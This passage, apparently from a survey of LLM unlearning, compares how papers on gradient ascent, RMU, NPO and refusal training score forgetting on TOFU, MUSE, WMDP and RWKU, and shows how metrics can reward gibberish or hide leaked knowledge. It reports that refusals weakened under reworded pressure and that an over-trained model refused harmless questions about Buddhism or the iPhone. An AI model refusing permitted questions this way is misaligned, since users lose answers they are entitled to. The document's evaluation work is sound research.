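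ReVa only works on a model that has already lost access to the knowledge. Without RMU first, the model refused 2.4% of the questions and its WMDP accuracy stayed at about 65%, compared with about 31% when RMU was applied first. The model also refuses less often under polite pressure. Over five rounds of reworded questions, the refusal rate fell from 64% to 25%. ReVa hardly improves multiple-choice behaviour either. The model chose "I don't know" either 3.2% or 7.2% of the time, as the paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same model.

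### Refusals with reasons

A model can also learn to explain why it won't answer. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* argues that people who see repeated symbols will think the model is unreliable, not that it has declined a harmful request. It also argues that a bare "I don't know" confuses users and leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

Its method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), uses a DeepSeek reasoning model to write, for every item in the forget set, a *reasoning trace* to determine whether the request falls within the forbidden subject and a refusal that offers a related, harmless topic. The model learns to produce the trace and then the refusal, while a GradDiff term with a weight of 0.1 suppresses the original content.

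The same DeepSeek model also scored the results from 0 to 10. Its scores could favour refusals in its own style, although a second judge gave only slightly lower scores on one TOFU task. The first three rows cover forget prompts and the last three material to keep.

| | WMDP-Bio: original | RMU | TRU | MUSE books: original | RMU | TRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.86 | 2.89 | 6.72 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 7.55 |
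| Rejection | 0.04 | 2.89 | 6.56 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 8.45 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.01 | 7.75 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 9.13 |
| Readability | 5.53 | 7.15 | 7.13 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 5.23 |
| Specificity | 3.45 | 6.42 | 2.56 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| Logic | 3.64 | 5.86 | 2.88 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

The paper reports that TRU's average on forget prompts also exceeded 6 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and MUSE's news articles. Its average on the biology questions fell by less than half a point when the researchers translated them into Spanish or Russian.

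TRU clearly refuses better than the alternatives, but the scale gives refusals high scores, so a model that guessed fluently like a retrained one would do badly on it. The scores for retained material need even more caution. After RMU is used to unlearn biology, the specificity score for answers to general questions nearly doubles, and it is hard to see why. For TRU on biology, the average of the three retention scores hardly changes, from 4.21 to 4.19, but only because a gain in readability offsets losses in specificity and logic.

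The reasoning traces seem to limit how far refusals spread. When the researchers trained on the refusals alone, the model refused forget prompts even more often, but its specificity on retained material fell to 0.15. When asked about a term in Tendai Buddhism, it refused on the grounds that the question contained "sensitive biological information about pathogens". The full TRU model tried to explain the term.

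How well the traces work depends on how the developer describes the forbidden subject. When the researchers described it as "personal information" instead of "author profile", the model declined to say when the first iPhone came out, when the *Titanic* sank, or where Sherlock Holmes lived. The paper's evaluation on TOFU has a similar problem. It measured the quality of refusals on questions about real authors, even though TOFU counts these as knowledge to keep. When the model had to forget a tenth of the fictitious authors, it scored 8 to 9 on these questions, which would be a sign of damage.

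### Private records, books and hazardous subjects

A real person with Maren Tolvik's history wouldn't want the model to output falsehoods about her, and she might not want anyone to notice that she had asked for deletion. These two interests can conflict. The answer "I don't know anything about her" serves both, provided the model gives the same answer about newly made-up names. If it invents birthplaces for other unknown people and gives that answer only about her, the difference reveals her request. The developer would then have to train the model to give that answer about unknown people in general, which goes beyond unlearning one record.

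In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) also favour refusals for private data, because they think a model shouldn't give illogical or misleading answers. They taught 1,000 invented personal profiles to models that process both images and text, made the models forget some of the profiles, and then asked reworded questions. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 10.

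In one model that had to forget 5% of the profiles, training on "I don't know" answers gave replies that scored 7.89 for making sense, compared with 1.69 for a version of GradDiff. But accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people fell only from 8.68 to 5.72, and it had been 0.85 before the model learned any profiles. Zeng and colleagues then refined the refusal training to protect other knowledge, and accuracy with their method was still 5.64. A model that refused the exact question it was trained on but answered a paraphrase would serve a person who had asked for deletion badly.

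For a private record, Mekala and colleagues' approach hides the deletion better than a refusal that stands out, but it makes the model say false things about a real person. Few people are likely to prefer that, so an admission of ignorance seems the better target wherever the model can give one consistently.

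## Which standard are gradient-ascent results judged against?

Most published evaluations of gradient ascent are negative, but for different reasons. Some find that the model has lost other abilities or no longer resembles a retrained model, and only a few penalize the gibberish itself. Gradient ascent often gets perfect scores for forgetting, because most of these scores improve as the model stops reproducing the forgotten text, whatever it produces instead.

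### TOFU and the best epoch

Zhang and colleagues state the retrained-model standard and measure results against it using TOFU's forget quality, which is the p-value from comparing truth ratios. They use the usual pass mark of 0.05.

When Llama 2 7B was trained to forget 5% or 10% of TOFU's authors, no version of gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.05, with or without a retain term. Forget quality rose at first, peaked below that threshold, and then dropped to tiny values as training went on. Gradient ascent failed at 10% even though the test there was slightly more lenient than one using all 400 questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated forget quality from at most 300 questions, so a method failed only at a gap of about 0.111, compared with 0.096 for all 400.

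Zhang and colleagues' chart comparing the methods shows each one at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which helps unstable methods most. NPO with a retain term reaches a plateau, so its best and last epochs are similar. Gradient ascent's forget quality falls by many orders of magnitude between its best epoch and its last, so a reader who saw only this chart would think the method came close to succeeding. Zhang and colleagues show the decline in a separate figure.

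Picking the best epoch also makes a p-value above 0.05 weaker evidence of forgetting, because each method gets several chances to reach one. If each of ten checkpoints independently had a 10% chance of exceeding 0.05, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The true effect is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and Zhang and colleagues averaged over five runs. Gradient ascent failed on the 5% and 10% forget sets even with this advantage, but it might have helped some methods on the 1% set, where several older ones passed.

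The more serious objection is a practical one. To find the peak, a developer has to compute forget quality at every checkpoint, which requires the retrained model. A developer who has that model could use it instead of the unlearned one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, instead ran a fixed number of epochs. They study how to build a forget set when the user supplies only a name, and they test gradient ascent as one of four training methods. On TOFU's own 1% forget set, four epochs of gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B raised forget quality from 0.0013 to 0.165, which is a pass, but lowered model utility from 0.63 to 0.33.

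NPO's forget quality in the same comparison was also exactly 0.165. With 40 questions, the gap between two sets of truth ratios can only change in steps of one fortieth, and 0.165 corresponds to a gap of ten steps. So gradient ascent met the retrained-model standard here, though on a lenient version of the test, and the remaining objection to it is its lost utility.

### MUSE and a near pass for a collapsed model

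Lee and colleagues state a strong form of the retrained-model standard, in which an unlearned model and a retrained one should ideally get similar results on any measure and any text. These are their results for news articles, including two versions of gradient ascent with a retain term. One version trains on the retain set in the ordinary way, and the other penalises changes in the model's predictions on it.

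| News articles | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| GA with retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA with prediction penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |

Despite the stated ideal, Lee and colleagues treat lower scores as better for both kinds of memorisation, so plain gradient ascent gets a perfect score. Scoring verbatim memorisation by distance from the retrained model would reverse the order of the three versions, putting the prediction penalty first (6.6 points away), retain training second (15.9), and plain gradient ascent last (20.8).

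PrivLeak measures closeness to the retrained model, and plain gradient ascent nearly passes. It misses the accepted range of −5 to 5 by 0.2, a difference of about 0.001 in the attack's AUC. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that only one of their eight methods avoids severe privacy leakage. They presumably mean plain gradient ascent, since it is the only method with a score near zero on news. But the resulting model can't answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

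Collapse probably produces this result in a membership inference attack. If every article is equally unfamiliar to a model, the AUC is 0.5 and PrivLeak is 6.4, close to the observed 5.2. (The paper's text puts the AUC for gradient ascent above 0.7, which does not fit its table.) On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent and NPO both collapsed, with PrivLeak scores of −25.0 and −24.3. Those scores would also fit an AUC of 0.5 if the retrained model's AUC on the books were about 0.67.

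Retain training restored about half of the model's utility on news, but PrivLeak rose to 108.1 because the damage now fell mainly on the forgotten articles, making them distinguishable from unseen ones. The prediction penalty preserved more utility but left almost as much privacy leakage as before unlearning. Each version of gradient ascent fails for a different reason, which depends largely on the retain term.

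The stopping rule matters too. Lee and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch where utility fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On news, the retrained model's utility was 55.0 and the original model's was 55.2, so plain gradient ascent must have gone from at least 55.0 at one check to 0 at the next. On the books, the original model's utility was already below the retrained model's, 66.9 against 74.5, so the rule almost certainly stopped gradient ascent after its first epoch, when utility was already 0.

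An epoch is a coarse interval for checking a method this unstable. In Zhang and colleagues' runs at 1%, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. Checking every few steps might have found a usable model on MUSE, though perhaps one that had forgotten little. Differences in such settings may also explain why Zhou and colleagues measured a utility of 5.9, and Lee and colleagues 27.3, for gradient ascent with a retain term on the same news articles.

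### WMDP, where gibberish did not hide the answers

Li, Pan and colleagues had no retrained model to compare against, so they used WMDP, MMLU and MT-Bench to test Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent method on Zephyr-7B.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 59.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |

The model scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score, so it could no longer hold a conversation. It still chose the right letter for nearly as many biology questions as before. Someone reading its replies would have concluded that it revealed nothing, but they could have recovered most of what it knew from the logits of the four answer letters. Gradient ascent fails here on forgetting as well as on utility, which is unusual.

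Gradient-ascent methods do much better on the forget score with other settings. In their study of the squeezing effect, Li, Wang and colleagues ran GradDiff on the same model and got 27% on biology and 28% on cybersecurity, close to the ideal of 25%, but MMLU fell to 43%. They used no conversation test for this task, so the MMLU score is the only sign of damage in their results.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* also uses Zephyr-7B, with a language model as judge. The judge gave gradient ascent and GradDiff 0.00 out of 10 on all six marks, for biology and for cybersecurity. These scores reflect the sample replies, in which the GradDiff model printed slashes and asterisks in response to questions about a vaccinia virus protein and the date the State of Israel was established.

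The zeros for unlearning quality are weak evidence of collapse by themselves. Models earn these marks by refusing coherently, and the original model, which had unlearned nothing, averaged only 0.36 on biology. A model that explains the viral protein therefore scores almost the same on this half of the test as one that prints slashes. The collapse shows in the other half, which covers material to keep, because the original model averaged 4.21 there.

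On the Harry Potter books, the same judge gave gradient ascent higher average marks than the original model on material the model was meant to retain (1.90 against 1.25). Lee and colleagues had measured a utility of 0 for gradient ascent on those books. The results come from different runs, but gradient ascent is unlikely to have improved the model, and the judge's marks are more doubtful than the utility measurement.

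### Stated goals and actual scores

Several of these papers set one requirement for unlearning but measure another. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) helps in comparing them because it provides a software library for running many unlearning methods and tests under the same conditions. The library contains plain gradient ascent, but the paper's ranking of methods leaves it out and includes GradDiff instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget real famous people.

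| Study and test | Stated goal | Forget score | What counts as better | Fluency scored on forget prompts? | Where gibberish costs points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, own tests | Stop unwanted output | Share of harmful, leaked or false replies | Lower | Reported, but not required | Only on ordinary prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues, TOFU | Behave like the retrained model | Forget quality | Closer to the retrained model | No, only sample replies | Model utility, and forget quality if truth ratios shift |
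| Lee and colleagues, MUSE | Behave like the retrained model on any measure | Two kinds of memorisation, and PrivLeak | Lower for memorisation, closer for PrivLeak | No | Utility, and PrivLeak if the damage is confined |
| Li, Pan and colleagues, WMDP | Remove hazardous knowledge and keep the rest | Multiple-choice accuracy | Lower, down to 25% | No | MT-Bench and MMLU |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, TOFU | Make forgotten answers and their rewordings unlikely | Memorisation, and similarity to the old answer | Lower | Yes | A mark for naturalness, and half of utility |
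| Dorna and colleagues, TOFU | Erase the influence of the forget set | Memorisation, and membership inference | Lower for memorisation, closer for membership inference | Yes | Half of utility |
| *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, WMDP and MUSE | Drive the probability of forgotten text close to zero | A judge's marks for relevance, rejection and helpfulness | Higher, for a coherent refusal | Yes | Every mark |
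| Li, Zhang and colleagues, RWKU and TOFU | Stop the model reproducing or reasoning correctly about a person | Word overlap, answer probability, forget quality | Lower for the first two, closer for forget quality | No | Utility tests |

Two of the eight papers clearly score something other than the standard they set. Lee and colleagues ask for closeness to the retrained model but use it for only one of their three forget scores. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* defines success as a very low probability for the forgotten text, which gradient ascent achieves better than almost any other method, but gives gradient ascent a score of zero because it doesn't produce a polite refusal.

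Two more papers are mixed. Dorna and colleagues call the retrained model the gold standard, but their memorisation score keeps rising even after a method has pushed memorisation below the retrained model's level. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume a user who only wants the information gone, but also include a comparison with the retrained model because TOFU provides one. In the remaining four papers, the measurements mostly match the stated goals. Eight papers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, particularly as all of them report results for gradient ascent or a closely related method.

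Li, Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of gibberish getting a perfect forget score. Their sample gradient-ascent reply repeats "always" over and over. It scores 0.00 on answer probability, word overlap and their version of the truth ratio, and lower is better on all three. They took this as evidence against the measures and added a judge who rates naturalness from 0 to 5.

### How one model came both first and last

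Dorna and colleagues' ranking shows how much the choice of standard can matter. They gave each method three scores from 0 to 1. The forgetting score is high when the model shows little memory of the answers. The privacy score is high when membership inference attacks give similar results on the unlearned and retrained models. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of replies to forget prompts. They took the harmonic mean of these scores, once with privacy and once without.

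| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% of TOFU | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Mean with privacy | Mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last of eight methods when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. The last-column values for the retrained model and SimNPO come from applying the formula to the rounded scores. (The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, apparently by mistake.) The ranking without privacy applies the suppression standard. The retrained model is mediocre by that standard, scoring barely half as much as GradDiff even though it was never trained on the data.

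GradDiff came last because it made the forgotten answers far too improbable, and the scores suggest that gibberish was not the cause. Utility is the harmonic mean of two scores, one of which is fluency on forget prompts. Neither score can exceed 1, so GradDiff's utility of 0.79 requires both to be at least 0.65. The model's replies to forget prompts therefore kept at least about 65% of the original model's fluency score, and its text mostly passed the gibberish classifier.

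This is partly a result of tuning. Dorna and colleagues allowed up to 27 trials per method and chose the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because measuring it requires a retrained model and extra unseen data, which a developer would not normally have. They therefore chose the models largely by the suppression standard, but then ranked them partly by how close they were to a retrained model. The trials could have included a more cautious GradDiff model that was closer to the retrained one but was rejected for a model that forgot more.

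Other researchers' settings produced quite different GradDiff models. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same library, model size and share of authors, but their GradDiff model forgot less than the retrained one (0.49 against 0.58 on their scale). *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which teaches a model which tokens matter for unlearning, tested GradDiff on removing 5% of TOFU from a similar model. A judge's score for knowledge of the forgotten answers fell only from 90.5 to 68.6. The model's repetition score hardly changed, and its replies won 50.5% of comparisons, so it seems to have stayed fluent while remembering a great deal.

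### Two gibberish models, test by test

The published models differ in too many ways to isolate what each test detects, so this section uses two invented models. The first puts nearly all its probability on "always" after every prompt. The second does so only after forget prompts and otherwise behaves exactly like the original model. When either model favors "always", it spreads the remaining probability equally over all other tokens. The word "always" never occurs in the test material. If the four answer letters tie, the test program picks A.

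| Score | Gibberish everywhere | Gibberish on forget prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | 25%, ideal | 25%, ideal |
| MMLU | About 25%, fails | Almost unchanged |
| MT-Bench | 1, fails | Unchanged |
| Word overlap with forgotten text (TOFU, MUSE) | 0, best possible | 0, best possible |
| Utility (TOFU, MUSE) | 0, fails | Unchanged |
| Forget quality (TOFU) | Below 0.0001, fails | Below 0.0001, fails |
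| PrivLeak (MUSE news) | 6.4, just fails | 112.8, fails |
| Fluency on forget prompts | Fails | Fails |

The first model fails nearly everywhere because it loses utility, as gradient ascent usually does in published results. Without the utility scores, it looks like an excellent unlearned model with a tiny privacy problem. The second model passes all three tests that Li, Pan and colleagues used, and would also pass the harder general tests that Fan and colleagues added.

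Both models in this example fail on forget quality. Every token in TOFU's prepared answers has the same probability, so every truth ratio is exactly 1. At least half of the retrained model's ratios must lie on one side of 1, so the largest gap between the two distributions of ratios is at least 0.5. Even the smallest forget set allows a gap of only about 0.3. But this result depends on how the leftover probability is spread. If it followed the retrained model's proportions, the second model would print the same gibberish and get a perfect forget quality. In practice, Mekala and colleagues' NPO model came fairly close to this. It did well on both of TOFU's headline numbers, although a judge rejected most of its replies.

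PrivLeak again puts the collapsed model ahead, within a point and a half of the accepted range, while the usable one is far outside.

Fluency on forget prompts is the only score on which both models reliably fail. Dorna and colleagues include it in utility, so either model would get zero for utility and zero overall. *Less is More* (2026), which proposes unlearning with very little of the user's data, reports answer fluency on the forget set alongside an exact-memorisation score. Its gradient-ascent model scored almost zero on memorisation, and the paper attributes this to the collapse of the model's replies, which it classifies as blank or nonsense. According to the paper, a refusal or an expression of uncertainty would be better.

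### Does the standard follow the field?

The benchmarks partly support the generalization that safety researchers use the suppression standard, while privacy and copyright researchers use the retrained-model standard. WMDP has no retrained model, but TOFU and MUSE both supply one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests gradient ascent and GradDiff on TOFU, calls retraining "the golden standard".

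The papers that use those benchmarks fit the summary less well. On TOFU alone, three papers use different standards, though all three test forgetting of the same invented authors and nominally concern privacy. Zhang and colleagues measure closeness to the retrained model. Li, Wang and colleagues prefer less memorisation and natural replies, so their best method can score 0.59 for forgetting and rank above the retrained model, which scores 0.58. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* tests for refusals.

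Safety researchers also disagree about the standard. Li, Pan and colleagues score multiple-choice answers to hazardous questions, Gandikota and colleagues also require fluent text on the subject, and Gu and colleagues expect the model to answer consistently that it doesn't know. None of the three groups compares the model with a retrained one, but the last two would fail a model that produced gibberish about viruses.

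RWKU is a fairer test of the summary because it concerns information about real people but has no retrained model. The base model learned about these celebrities from its general training data, and nobody is going to filter that data and retrain the model for a benchmark. If the field decided the standard, researchers would look for a substitute for the retrained model. Instead, RWKU does what a weapons researcher might have done and scores forgetting by word overlap with the correct answer, where lower is better.

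Gradient ascent fails there in a third way, in which the model does not collapse but forgets too little by the suppression standard. With a low learning rate and RWKU's own forget data, Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced the forget score, which measures overlap, only from 0.68 to 0.60 on Llama 2 7B, while the score for neighbouring facts fell from 0.69 to 0.64. With a retain term and a slightly lower learning rate, the forget score fell further, to 0.53, and the neighbour score was 0.65.

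Whether a retrained model is available therefore predicts the choice of standard better than the research field does, though imperfectly. Researchers almost never measure closeness to a retrained model when they would have to build one themselves, and some don't measure it even when a benchmark provides one.
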